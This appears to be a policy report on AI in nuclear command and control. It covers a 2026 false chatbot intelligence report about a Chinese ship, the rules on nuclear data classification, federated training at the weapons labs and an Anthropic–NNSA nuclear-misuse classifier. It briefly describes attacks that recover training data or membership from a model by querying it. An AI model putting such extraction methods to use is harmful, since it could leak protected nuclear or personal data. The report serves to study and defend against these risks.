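| United States | Faster decision-making at STRATCOM | Official statement of intent |
| United States | Communications diagnostics, bomber maintenance | Inference from official and industry documents |
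| China | Satellite image analysis and combining sensor data | Contract records from 2020 |
| China | Predicting the path of hypersonic weapons | Press report on military research |
| China | Guidance of the DF-26 missile | Inference |
| India | Production of the Agni and Prithvi missiles | Statement by a government laboratory's director |
| India | Faster image processing on Rafale jets | Industry description of the equipment |
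| Russia | Partly automated retaliation (Perimeter) | Historical accounts of an older, rule-based system |

Military contracts are the strongest evidence of what China's forces use, but they are old. In 2020, the military's space and cyber force, since broken up, ordered software that analyzes images, combines data from several sources and warns of cyberattacks. That year the Chinese navy also bought ocean mapping from a company whose underwater drones might help detect submarines. According to more recent reports, the military uses the language model DeepSeek for non-combat support.

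The claims about Chinese missiles are weaker. Saalman's summary lists the DF-26, which can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, among the systems with AI-enabled functions, but the detailed account says only that AI "would" improve the missile's ability to hit moving ships. The survey also cites a report that AI gave China's Jilin-1 satellite 95% precision in identifying small objects. In the technical sense, this means that 95% of the objects it flagged were correctly identified. It doesn't show how many objects the software missed, which an attacker looking for every hidden launcher would need to know.

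The Chinese company MizarVision claimed on its website that it had located American weapons in the Middle East before the Iran war and could follow the transport of American medium-range missiles in Asia "in real time" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The company doesn't name its clients. It analyzes satellite images and the position signals that ships and aircraft broadcast, but a crew hiding a nuclear missile would not send such signals.

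Saalman's account of China's command structure shows how AI used in conventional war could affect nuclear warning. In a nuclear war, orders would probably go from the Central Military Commission, the top military body, straight to launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional campaigns. But joint command posts in each theater reportedly collect and analyze early-warning data. An AI tool that their staff use for conventional war could therefore influence the warnings the commission receives, even if the tool has no connection to the launch units.

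India has said little publicly about AI in its nuclear forces. A 2022 defense ministry report on military AI lists many uses but does not contain the word "nuclear". In 2025, the director of a government missile laboratory said that AI was streamlining production of several missiles, some of which can carry nuclear warheads, but this use does not involve launch decisions.

There is even less evidence on Russia. Perimeter followed fixed rules, so we can learn little from it about Russia's use of machine learning. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Vladimir Putin announced in 2018. Poseidon would have to steer itself over long distances, but a conventional autopilot could do much of that.

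### How a false report could reach a nuclear decision

In spring 2026, during the Iran war, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* gives the sequence:

1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had information about the ship's cargo list.
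2. An analyst asked a chatbot to examine it. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report.
4. The report circulated, and military officials treated it like any other.
5. Forces prepared to intercept the ship. Two sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board and that aircraft were in the air.
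6. Shortly beforehand, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered the error and called off the operation.

The third step probably made the error harder to catch. People know that a chatbot can be wrong, but an officer reading a report in the usual format would assume an analyst had weighed the evidence. Officials told CNN that the government has no single standard for checking information from AI.

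The story rests on four anonymous sources. Neither the Pentagon nor the commands involved commented, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst used. One source said the report "almost started a war". *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) says the incident could have led to human extinction. But nobody boarded the ship, and China could have answered a boarding with a protest rather than force. Still, the American military was preparing to use force against a ship from a nuclear-armed country because of a chatbot's mistake.

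Such a report can officially enter nuclear command through its monitoring function. As Shanahan explained in 2025, American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions: managing forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing forces. Monitoring includes gathering information on "emerging nuclear powers" and on important events around the world. A ship carrying parts for nuclear weapons would interest the people who do this, but no source shows that the report reached them.

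Suppose three military commands each sent STRATCOM a report that China was supplying a nuclear weapons program. In this invented example, STRATCOM's staff start with a 1% estimate that the claim is true, and such a report is ten times as likely if it is true as if it is false. One report would raise the estimate to 9%, and three independent reports would raise it to 91%. But if all three reports repeat a claim from the same chatbot, the estimate should still be 9%. Treating them as independent is a mistake that intelligence analysts call circular reporting. It is much older than AI, but AI makes it easier to rewrite one claim in several forms that look unrelated.

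Officers who believed the 91% figure might recommend putting some forces on alert. China would see the alert without knowing the reason and might take precautions of its own. If a satellite then reported an ambiguous flash over China, the officers on the warning call would already be expecting trouble. People could stop this sequence at many points, for example by asking to see the original cargo list, but they would have to know to ask.

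### Shanahan's argument about information

In a speech on September 11, 2026, published as *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan argued that the greatest danger may come from AI that changes what commanders believe, speeds up their decisions and increasingly acts on people's behalf, rather than from giving AI authority over nuclear weapons. He thought progress in AI over the previous year had made these risks worse.

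His reasoning starts from the number of connections. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many other military networks feed into them or could. A ban on automated launch would cover none of those networks. An error could start in one of them, pass through several others and reach a leader who does not know that AI was involved. An opponent could also plant the error, for example with a fake recording of a general discussing an attack.

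In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) add that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. A president with seven minutes to decide can read perhaps two pages. If software produces 50, another person or program has to choose which two the president sees, and that choice may matter more than anything in the 48 pages left out.

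Leaders acted on bad intelligence before they had language models. The United States, for example, invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of weapons that did not exist. Shanahan accepts that some effects of AI may differ little from what came before. But a widely used model can make the same mistake in hundreds of offices on the same day, whereas a human analyst who misreads cargo lists affects only their own reports.

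One can think automated launch would be worse and still agree with Shanahan about priorities. A machine with launch authority could turn one error into a nuclear attack, while people and sensors still have a chance to catch a false belief. Shanahan's argument is about likelihood. Governments understand the danger of automated launch and can prohibit it fairly easily, but they can hardly prohibit every chatbot that might influence an intelligence report. The ship incident supports him, since the chatbot had no authority over any weapon.

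In his 2025 article, Shanahan called first for detailed studies of how AI affects nuclear decisions, covering both nuclear command and the conventional systems around it. The studies would include red teaming, in which specialists deliberately try to make a system fail. As a minimum step on generative AI, he wanted national security leaders to require analysts to disclose its use in assessments that support nuclear planning. Such a disclosure might have led someone to check the ship report sooner, but if most reports eventually carry one, readers will stop noticing it. Linking each important claim to its original document would be more useful, because readers could then check the claim whether a person or a program had written it.

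### India's strikes on Pakistan in 2025

During the conflict of May 2025, India attacked several Pakistani air bases. One of them, Nur Khan, is near the headquarters of the organization that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Another, at Sargodha, is close to the Kirana Hills, where outside analysts have long suspected that Pakistan stores nuclear weapons. Claims soon spread online that India had hit a nuclear storage site in the hills and caused a radiation leak.

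Air Marshal A.K. Bharti, who was in charge of India's air operations, denied at a briefing on May 12 that India had hit the Kirana Hills. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, said that according to the information it had, no nuclear facility in Pakistan had leaked radiation. This is good evidence against the leak but weaker evidence against a strike, because a missile could hit a tunnel entrance without releasing radiation. In July 2025, Damien Symon, who analyzes satellite images, published one that he interpreted as showing an impact in the hills. Even if he is right, the image does not establish what India was aiming at.

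It is unproven that India deliberately attacked Pakistan's nuclear weapons. But even the strikes that India acknowledges are troubling, because they hit bases near places that matter to Pakistan's nuclear forces. Pakistani officers could not have known in advance where the next missile would land, and one Pakistani official said they had less than a minute to judge what it was carrying.

There is no public evidence that AI chose any of these targets. The one relevant claim about AI is that it helped calm a crisis between the two countries. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that officials at Rhombus, an American company that sells predictions to armed forces, said its software had identified activity at Pakistani bases that could have been mistaken for nuclear preparations. The officials were describing their own company's product and may have been referring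 to a different crisis. The idea is still plausible, because AI could make war less likely by correctly recognizing routine activity.

### Disabling missiles before launch

The New Republic expresses more concern about the use of such predictions in operations to stop missiles before they take off. American planners call these operations "left of launch" because they come to the left of the launch on a timeline. They include cyberattacks, sabotage and strikes on launchers. A 2014 memo by the heads of the US Army and Navy proposed using them in missile defense, and a later review under the first Trump administration made attacks on missiles before launch part of its approach.

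The argument for attacking missiles before launch is that interceptors are expensive and may miss, while a cyberattack might stop a North Korean missile without killing anyone. The physicist Laura Grego objected that the ability to strike launchers in advance amounts to a first-strike capability, whatever its owner calls it. Russia and China can't tell from the equipment whether the United States would use it only against North Korea.

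AI could help in two ways, by finding the launcher and by predicting that it is about to fire. The prediction is harder to check than a missile warning. Officers can check a satellite's launch warning against radar, but no sensor can detect whether a crew intends to fire, and crews also raise missiles and load fuel in exercises. If officers wait until the missile takes off, they will know the launch is real but will have lost the chance to prevent it.

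Rhombus has a $200 million contract with the US Air Force for AI that supports strategic decisions, and reportedly tracks North Korean launches for an unnamed government. According to The New Republic, one of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78%) were accurate. It is hard to judge the product by this figure without knowing what it predicted, because some predictions, such as that a country will not start a nuclear war on a given day, are almost always correct.

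The article cites contracts and commanders' statements to argue that the AI used in Iran is now coming to the nuclear arsenal. This seems to conflict with Scharre and Depp's view that nuclear integration is a low priority, but both could be right because Scharre and Depp were discussing AI in America's own nuclear operations. Software that finds an enemy's missiles is part of intelligence and missile defense, and it could threaten that enemy's nuclear forces without being connected to American nuclear command. The cabinet games by Schneider and colleagues are a reason to take this threat seriously, since the only teams that used nuclear weapons were those with a cyberattack that could stop the other side's launch.

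### What secrecy hides

Outsiders can't compare countries fairly, because the available evidence depends partly on how much each government publishes. Saalman found that the United States releases by far the most official material on AI and nuclear weapons, with China a distant second. Indian diplomats refused to discuss the subject. A country with no known uses of AI in nuclear command may have none, or may have kept them secret.

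Even for the United States, the most useful information isn't public: how often officers reject Maven's suggestions, how often those suggestions are wrong, and which AI-assisted reports reach STRATCOM. Governments have good reason to keep some of this secret, since an enemy that knew what the software overlooks could use that knowledge to hide its weapons. But secrecy may also lead a rival to assume that the software works extremely well.

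Known incidents are also an unreliable guide to how often mistakes happen. The public learned about the Chinese ship months later, and only because people talked to reporters. Mistakes that an analyst catches at once rarely make the news. If nobody catches a mistake, it stays in the files as ordinary intelligence, and later analysts, or the software they use, may rely on it.

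## Rules on the use of nuclear data in AI

The rules on which files analysts and software can see are fairly flexible for most American military secrets. They are stricter for data about nuclear weapons and nuclear command, and officials wrote these stricter rules with documents in mind.

### The legal categories

Most American military secrets are "national security information". An official decides that releasing a piece of information would damage national security and marks it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Anyone who wants to see it needs a security clearance at that level and a "need to know", meaning their official duties require it. The secrecy usually ends on a set date unless the government has exempted the document.

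Nuclear weapons data come under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Its main category, Restricted Data, covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has seen it. It has no expiry date, and only the Energy Department, which is responsible for designing and building American nuclear weapons, can declassify it. One good reason for the difference is that a weapon design from 1975 could still help someone build a weapon, whereas war plans of that age are now mostly of historical interest.

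Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, despite its name. The Energy and Defense departments moved it out of the Restricted Data category because it mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons. Examples include the size of the stockpile and where the weapons are stored. Both departments must agree to declassify it.

The Department of Defense's *Access to and Dissemination of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2011) applies the same two tests, clearance and need to know, to Restricted Data inside the department as to other classified information. The rules are stricter when the data moves between agencies or to another country. A Pentagon employee who wants data held by the Energy Department needs an authorized official to certify the need, and nobody may give Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data to a foreign government without an agreement under the Atomic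 Energy Act.

Some nuclear data has further protection. The Pentagon uses the label Critical Nuclear Weapon Design Information, the Energy Department uses numbered "Sigma" categories, and the armed forces use the category Nuclear Command and Control Extremely Sensitive Information (NC2-ESI). The table draws on the Pentagon instruction, the Department of Defense's *The Nuclear Weapons Handbook 2020* (2020), the Department of Energy's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2011) and the U.S. Navy's *Safeguarding Nuclear Command and Control Extremely Sensitive Information* (2023).

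| Category | What it covers | Who grants access | How it is stricter than an ordinary secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Design, manufacture and use of weapons; nuclear material | Only four agencies, including the Energy Department and the Pentagon | Secret from the start; only the Energy Department can declassify it |
| Formerly Restricted Data | Stockpile size, yields, storage and deployment sites | The same four agencies | Two departments must agree to declassify it; special limits on foreign sharing |
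| Critical Nuclear Weapon Design Information | How nuclear weapons and their components work | Pentagon managers, who must reject any request without a full justification | A security briefing and, with rare exceptions, US citizenship |
| Sigma 14 and 15 | Features that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon, and their weaknesses | The Energy Department, for named individuals only | Top Secret clearance or its equivalent; banned from the Pentagon's Secret network |
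| Sigma 18 | Complete weapon designs, and software for designing weapons | The Energy Department | Can apply to a collection of documents when it applies to none of them separately |
| Sigma 20 | Improvised nuclear devices | The Energy Department, for named individuals only | The same clearance and network ban as Sigma 14 and 15 |
| NC2-ESI | Nuclear command and control | Designated military authorities | Separate rules from the Joint Chiefs of Staff; the Navy files an annual report |

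Nuclear Command and Control-Extremely Sensitive Information (NC2-ESI) is the category most directly about nuclear command. It replaced a label for material on the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the former American plan for nuclear war. The Navy officers who can grant access to NC2-ESI include the head of the weapons school for the aircraft that relay launch orders to submarines.

None of these categories was made for AI. The Pentagon's instruction on Restricted Data, last amended in 2018, never mentions it, and the Navy did not list AI among the major changes when it revised its NC2-ESI rules in 2023. But Sigma 18 already covers some software, and the legal definition of Restricted Data is broad enough to include AI. The definition covers "all data" on its subjects in any form, which could include a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model responds.

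The handling rules fit AI less well. Under the Pentagon's instruction, staff must mark each paragraph of a document with its classification, keep Sigma 14 papers in a separate safe or locked drawer, and protect Restricted Data files on the Secret network with a Microsoft Office password. Staff cannot mark a model paragraph by paragraph, because it consists of billions of weights. The Department of Energy (2025) asked industry for ideas on how to "anonymize and desensitize data" or use training methods that preserve privacy, which suggests that officials had not settled on a method.

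### A surveillance video and a nuclear command record

Two invented records show how the rules work. The first, a drone video of a road, is classified Secret and is ordinary national security information. The second is the record of a nuclear command exercise, including the options that officers discussed and the locations of the weapons. It would probably be NC2-ESI, and the passages on weapon locations would be Formerly Restricted Data. The steps in the table roughly follow the life cycle of military data in *Bytes and Battles* (2024), a CIGI paper by two United Nations researchers.

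| Step | Drone video | Nuclear command record |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Cameras produce new footage every day | Exercises are rare, and no nuclear war has supplied real examples |
| Pooling | Cleared staff can combine it with other footage if their work requires it | Everyone who can open the pool needs NC2-ESI access |
| Labeling | A cleared analyst can tag the vehicles | Analysts need the extra access before they can tag anything |
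| Training | The Pentagon plans secure data centers for this | No public evidence shows that anyone has done it |
| Testing | Engineers can start with commercial satellite images | No commercial equivalent exists, so outside testers need invented examples |
| Deployment | Many people on a classified network can use the model | Only people with access to everything it learned should use it |
| Sharing with companies | Cleared employees may see it in rare cases | Employees also need the extra access |
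| Sharing with allies | Officials apply the ordinary rules on foreign release | The passages on weapon locations need an agreement under the Atomic Energy Act |

If one passage of Formerly Restricted Data is added to an otherwise ordinary classified document, the whole document loses its automatic declassification date. An engineer who merges conventional and nuclear files to get a larger dataset may therefore put the conventional material under nuclear rules too.

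Labeling also includes deciding how secret a record is, and the Pentagon wants AI to help. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the deputy defense secretary ordered a small trial in October 2026 of an Air Force system called ACME. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the official reference for all the department's original classification decisions, which designated officials have always made. The department has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages, and the Air Force described the present process as slow and full of errors in a notice to industry.

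Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told reporters that most information isn't sensitive enough for a wrong label to matter much. He worried more that software could make mistakes faster, and that an adversary could piece together a secret from many individually harmless releases. At a hypothetical error rate of one page in 1,000, software would mislabel 140,000 pages in a backlog of 140 million. The Pentagon has no authority to declassify Restricted Data, with or without AI. But old non-nuclear files may contain an unmarked sentence about where nuclear weapons were, and a program that missed it could recommend releasing the page.

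The United States can share nuclear data with allies, but the process is slow. A 1958 agreement allows it to give Britain some nuclear weapons data, and a joint office of the Energy and Defense departments must clear such material before it goes to NATO. Although that office can remove a page from a report, it can't remove the page's contents from a model already trained on it.

### Reading a document and learning from it

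A language model can use a secret document without permanently storing it in its weights. In the usual method, retrieval, a search program finds documents relevant to a question and adds their text to the model's instructions, and the model answers from that text. The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* compares this to a secure room and quotes the head of a data company, who says analysts can retrieve only what their jobs allow.

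In training, a program measures how well the model predicts each next word of a document, then adjusts the weights slightly to improve those predictions. The program repeats this over an enormous number of documents. The model can then use what it has learned without access to the documents, and can sometimes reproduce whole passages.

An outsider may be able to extract nuclear data from a model trained on it. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) describes attacks that recover training data from a model, or reveal whether a particular item was in that data, by asking the model questions and studying its answers. It also points out that an American order restricting the transfer of bulk personal data does not extend to models trained on that data. The attacks don't always work, and a model on a closed network has fewer potential attackers. But engineers have no reliable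 way to find all the traces of a document in a model's weights, so the surest remedy is to train the model again without it.

Training can also break down the barriers between people who are all cleared but work on different secrets. Suppose 1,000 people work around five secret programs, and each program admits 200 of them at random. With retrieval, all 1,000 can use the same model, because the search program checks each person's permissions before fetching anything. A model trained on all five programs could reveal any of them, so only people admitted to all five should use it. The expected number of such people is:

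1,000 × 0.2^5 ≈ 0.3

In real organizations, a few senior people would qualify because they have access to many programs, but most of the intended users would not. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the AI policy specialist Aalok Mehta warned that a shared model could reveal secrets from its training to staff who lack the clearance to see them. Engineers could train a separate model for each program, but each model would learn from less data.

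A model may also combine facts that are harmless separately. Food deliveries, crew leave and tugboat bookings might together show when a missile submarine will sail. The Energy Department already addresses this problem for documents. A set of documents that together contain a complete weapon design is marked Sigma 18, but each document loses that marking when someone takes it out of the set. A model trained on the separate documents might learn the complete design even though nobody had assembled the set and marked it.

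Retrieval doesn't remove this danger, since a model can still combine ten documents it reads for one answer. But the search program can record which documents the model read, so users can follow the American rule that people who summarize secrets must carry the original markings over to the summary. When a model answers from its training, users usually can't trace a sentence to particular documents, so they don't know which markings to apply.

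### OpenAI's models on a nuclear weapons computer

The three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons program. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer that the laboratory had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Scientists at all three laboratories share the machine. The announcement mentions research on how plutonium ages and on guardrails against biological threats.

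This case involves running a finished model for weapons science rather than nuclear command, and the announcement does not mention training a model on secrets. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) describes the underlying agreement, which promised "careful and selective review" of uses in nuclear security and advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. Outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers have ever refused a use.

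NNSA has since prepared to use AI more in classified settings. In December 2025, NNSA's *Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security* (2025) asked companies how they could train and adapt models in such settings, with aims that included developing nuclear weapons faster and improving efforts to stop their spread. FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot* reported a $10 million trial of AI in a classified cloud run by Amazon. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced the first cloud system with agency-wide authorization to process Secret Restricted Data, also with Amazon. It will host the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, the government's program to speed up science with AI. Nuclear Engineering International lists the archive of classified nuclear tests and experiments among the data that the government hopes to use in the program.

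The agency's head, Brandon Williams, explained the hurry in FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. NNSA had been the leading customer for supercomputers for 30 years, but companies now spend far more on AI than the government does, and he thought an agency that built its own isolated system would end up with an obsolete one. This is a strong argument for using commercial technology, but it doesn't show that a commercial model needs to learn from Restricted Data, because NNSA could also replace an old model with a new one if the model only retrieved the data.

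### How federated training works

The three laboratories hold data that they can't easily give each other. They have tried a method called federated training, which builds one model without bringing the data together. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* describes the project, which works roughly as follows:

1. Each laboratory puts its documents into a common format and keeps them on its own computers.
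2. All three start with identical copies of a model.
3. Each laboratory trains its copy on its own documents for one round, so the three copies become slightly different.
4. The laboratories exchange the new weights, but not the documents, and software averages the three sets.
5. Each laboratory replaces its copy with the average and begins the next round.

If a weight is 0.2 at Sandia, 0.3 at Los Alamos and 0.7 at Livermore after a round of training, the software averages the three values, and all three laboratories continue with 0.4. It does the same for every other weight. After many rounds, the shared model has learned from all the laboratories' documents, although no laboratory has seen another's.

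The project produced a working prototype called Chandler. Its sponsors say that NNSA will need to train and retrain models on classified data, but no public evidence shows that the prototype used any.

Federated training avoids a central pool of data that a spy could copy in one theft, but it does not stop the model from memorizing documents. Every laboratory receives the averaged weights, which contain traces of all three collections. Even a laboratory that saw only this average could multiply it by three and subtract its own weights to get the sum of the other two laboratories' weights. The researchers say they still have to ensure that the model will not memorize or reproduce the data.

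A memorandum between the three laboratories covers how they manage data and transfer model weights. It is the closest thing in the public record to a rule written for AI and nuclear weapons data. The laboratories already work for the same agency, so the memorandum would be much harder to extend to a company or an ally whose staff lack the same access.

### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

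In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, the companies' models had answered questions about such data without learning from it. According to beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, which quotes the report at length, the material could include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* adds that a copy of the model would go to an accredited data center, that company employees with clearances would see the data only in rare cases, and that the Pentagon would first test how well models performed with unclassified data such as commercial satellite images.

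The examples are all conventional, and nothing in the reports suggests that the plan covers NC2-ESI or Restricted Data. The reports rely largely on one unnamed official, and the Pentagon did not comment.

The official said that the Pentagon would still own the data. That leaves open who would control the trained weights, which matters because the Pentagon can fall out with a supplier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, who said in September that about 90% of the military's classified systems had moved from Anthropic's models to others. When a model only reads documents, they stay where they are and a new model can read them. If the Pentagon had trained Anthropic's model on secrets, it would have had to repeat the training with another company's model, then decide who could keep or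 destroy the old weights.

### The classifier that Anthropic built with NNSA

Anthropic wanted to know whether its public model, Claude, could help someone build a nuclear weapon, but the people who could recognize a dangerous answer could not tell the company everything they knew. Experts from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing Claude in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading commercial model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

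After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Officials wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, then generated test prompts from examples that NNSA supplied. NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of invented prompts at more than 300. Using invented prompts also protected users, since Anthropic did not have to give the government real conversations.

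In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts, raised no false alarms and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Nearly three quarters of the prompts must therefore have been dangerous. If there were 300 in total, only about 80 were harmless, and with so few, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4%, at 95% confidence. Real conversations about nuclear weapons are rarely dangerous, so even a much lower rate could produce more false alarms than correct ones.

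Once the classifier was monitoring real users, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second program, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic has not published how often the classifier misses a real attempt, which would be hard to measure without knowing of attempts it had missed.

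The project shows that a government can share part of what it knows without releasing the underlying secrets. The same approach might work for some conventional software. For example, a list of signs that a radar belongs to a nuclear warning network could help planners avoid the radar without showing them how the network operates. But officials would have to judge whether the list revealed too much.

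### "Born secret" answers and weights

Restricted Data is classified without any official decision, so lawyers call it "born secret". It can originate outside the government. In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information, and the government classified his work. Perhaps a language model can create Restricted Data too.

The leading court case began in 1979, when the writer Howard Morland prepared an article on the hydrogen bomb for the magazine *The Progressive*, using interviews and public sources. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act to stop publication. It accepted that the separate facts were public but argued that Morland had revealed something new by combining them. The judge granted a preliminary injunction, which blocked the article while the case continued. The government dropped the case later that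 year after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on whether the "born secret" doctrine is constitutional.

Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* argues that a court could treat a model's instructions for building a nuclear weapon as Restricted Data even if the model had assembled them entirely from public sources. The Atomic Energy Act punishes people who communicate such data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. In the *Progressive* case, the judge seems to have inferred that the magazine had reason to believe this from how harmful the information was. Zhang and Henderson think that an AI company's own warnings about nuclear misuse could likewise help show that it had such reason. If they are right, the law gives companies a reason to say less about the risks they find.

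It is harder to say whether a model's weights are Restricted Data. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so if someone could get nuclear secrets out of it, Zhang and Henderson think the weights themselves might be Restricted Data from the moment training put the information there. A company that keeps its weights private can filter the model's answers. In that case, they suggest, perhaps only the answers would be Restricted Data.

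This distinction makes practical sense, because nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. It is less convincing as a reading of the Act. A drawing has the same legal status in a locked safe as on a desk, so it would be odd if a filter changed the status of the same weights. Filters also fail, and thieves can copy private weights.

The analogy with the *Progressive* case has limits too. The ruling does not bind other courts. Morland also knew what he had written, while a company may not know what its model can produce. It cannot easily find out, because part of the guidance on what counts as Restricted Data is secret. Zhang and Henderson therefore want the government to set clear thresholds and offer evaluations to smaller developers as well as the largest companies.

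The "born secret" doctrine protects weapon designs much better than information about nuclear command. A model that used public sources to estimate how many minutes a president has to decide whether to launch would be repeating work that Blair and others have published. An official could classify such an estimate if the government made it, but a private estimate would probably not be classified automatically.

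### What the rules cost

Strict rules reduce the data available for training, which is already scarce for nuclear warning. Emily Harding, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls this a Catch-22, because too much data creates a security risk and too little makes the tools ineffective. The effect varies greatly between uses. Software that distinguishes a rocket plume from sunlight needs satellite recordings, not weapon designs or war plans, so restricting the nuclear categories would remove little of the data it needs. A program that looks for faults in the transmission of launch orders might need examples of the messages that the rules protect.

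Secrecy also reduces outside testing. An independent researcher can buy satellite images and measure how often a vehicle classifier fails, but can't do the same with a model trained on NC2-ESI. A researcher who gets a public model to give an alarming answer may be unable to publish it, and may not know whether it is correct. NNSA can test models on everyone's behalf, but then much depends on its relationship with each company. Salem reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that after President Trump banned Anthropic's technology, the Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with the company and its uses of the technology. A dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons could therefore have interrupted work on preventing nuclear misuse.

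Separating nuclear from conventional data can make an accidental conventional strike on a nuclear system more likely, because planners can't avoid a system they don't know about. American law treats information on foreign nuclear programs as Restricted Data until officials move it to a less restricted category. Targeting software on an ordinary classified network may lack information that hasn't been moved, and may therefore suggest a strike on a site that a specialist would have recognized as nuclear.

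The barrier is worth having. Someone who learned from a single document how to defeat a weapon's locks or block a launch order could do enormous harm, and a model's weights are easy to copy. A somewhat less accurate maintenance program is a small loss by comparison. The case for strictness is weaker for old exercise records whose procedures have changed, although an outsider can't judge how much they would still reveal.

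Even perfect enforcement would leave a large gap, because the categories depend on what information contains, not on which decisions it influences. The false report about the Chinese ship, for example, could have reached officers who monitor nuclear threats without containing any American nuclear secret. Once officials remove intelligence about a foreign nuclear program from the Restricted Data category, staff handle it like other information classified at the same level. A conventional AI tool may therefore be allowed to summarize the reports that matter most to a president, such as those on whether a rival is preparing to attack.

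Khlaaf and colleagues make a broader version of this objection, arguing that policymakers have focused on whether AI could help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and have neglected the surveillance and targeting systems that armed forces already use. They suggest considering a complete separation of military AI from commercial models. Separation would prevent some errors and block some routes for attack, but software built only for the military can also make errors, and armed forces would lose access to most of the best models.

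A narrower rule could apply to decisions instead of data, and require original sources for any AI-assisted assessment sent to a nuclear command staff. This would be hard to enforce once several offices had rewritten the same claim, because the last author might not know that AI had produced the first version.

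## Commitments to human control of nuclear weapons

Several nuclear-armed states have promised that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. No treaty contains this promise, and its wording varies. Some versions cover only the decision to launch, while others also cover the warnings and advice that lead to it.

### What governments have promised

The Biden administration made the broadest American promise in its public statement of nuclear policy, the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Informing a decision should include judging a satellite warning and drafting the options a president sees. But the review did not define "critical", so officials could argue that the promise doesn't cover software that filters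 sunlight out of satellite data before any officer sees it. A later president can also replace the review without Congress's approval.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States had used nearly the same words three months earlier, in a working paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The paper states their policy but creates no legal duty. The UN General Assembly quoted this wording in 2025 but attributed it only to France and the United Kingdom. Leaving out the United States may have been a drafting choice rather than a sign that American policy had changed.

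China did not join that paper. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a narrower point, the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Under this wording, an AI system could detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order. The statement has no expiry date, but it does not define its terms or provide any means of enforcement, and Biden left office two months later.

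Congress wrote a related policy into the annual defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025. Under the act, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that authenticate orders and the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. The policy outlasts the president who signed it, but it carries no penalty and does not restrict spending. A 2023 bill that Congress did not pass would have gone further by denying money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

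China's November 2025 white paper on arms control calls for human control of weapon systems in general and repeats the country's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. A government that keeps this pledge has no use for an AI system that recommends a first strike, but it still has to determine whether a warning of attack is real.

In October 2026, Manish Tewari, a member of India's parliament, told a UN committee on the country's behalf that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls* (2026).

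### Votes at the United Nations

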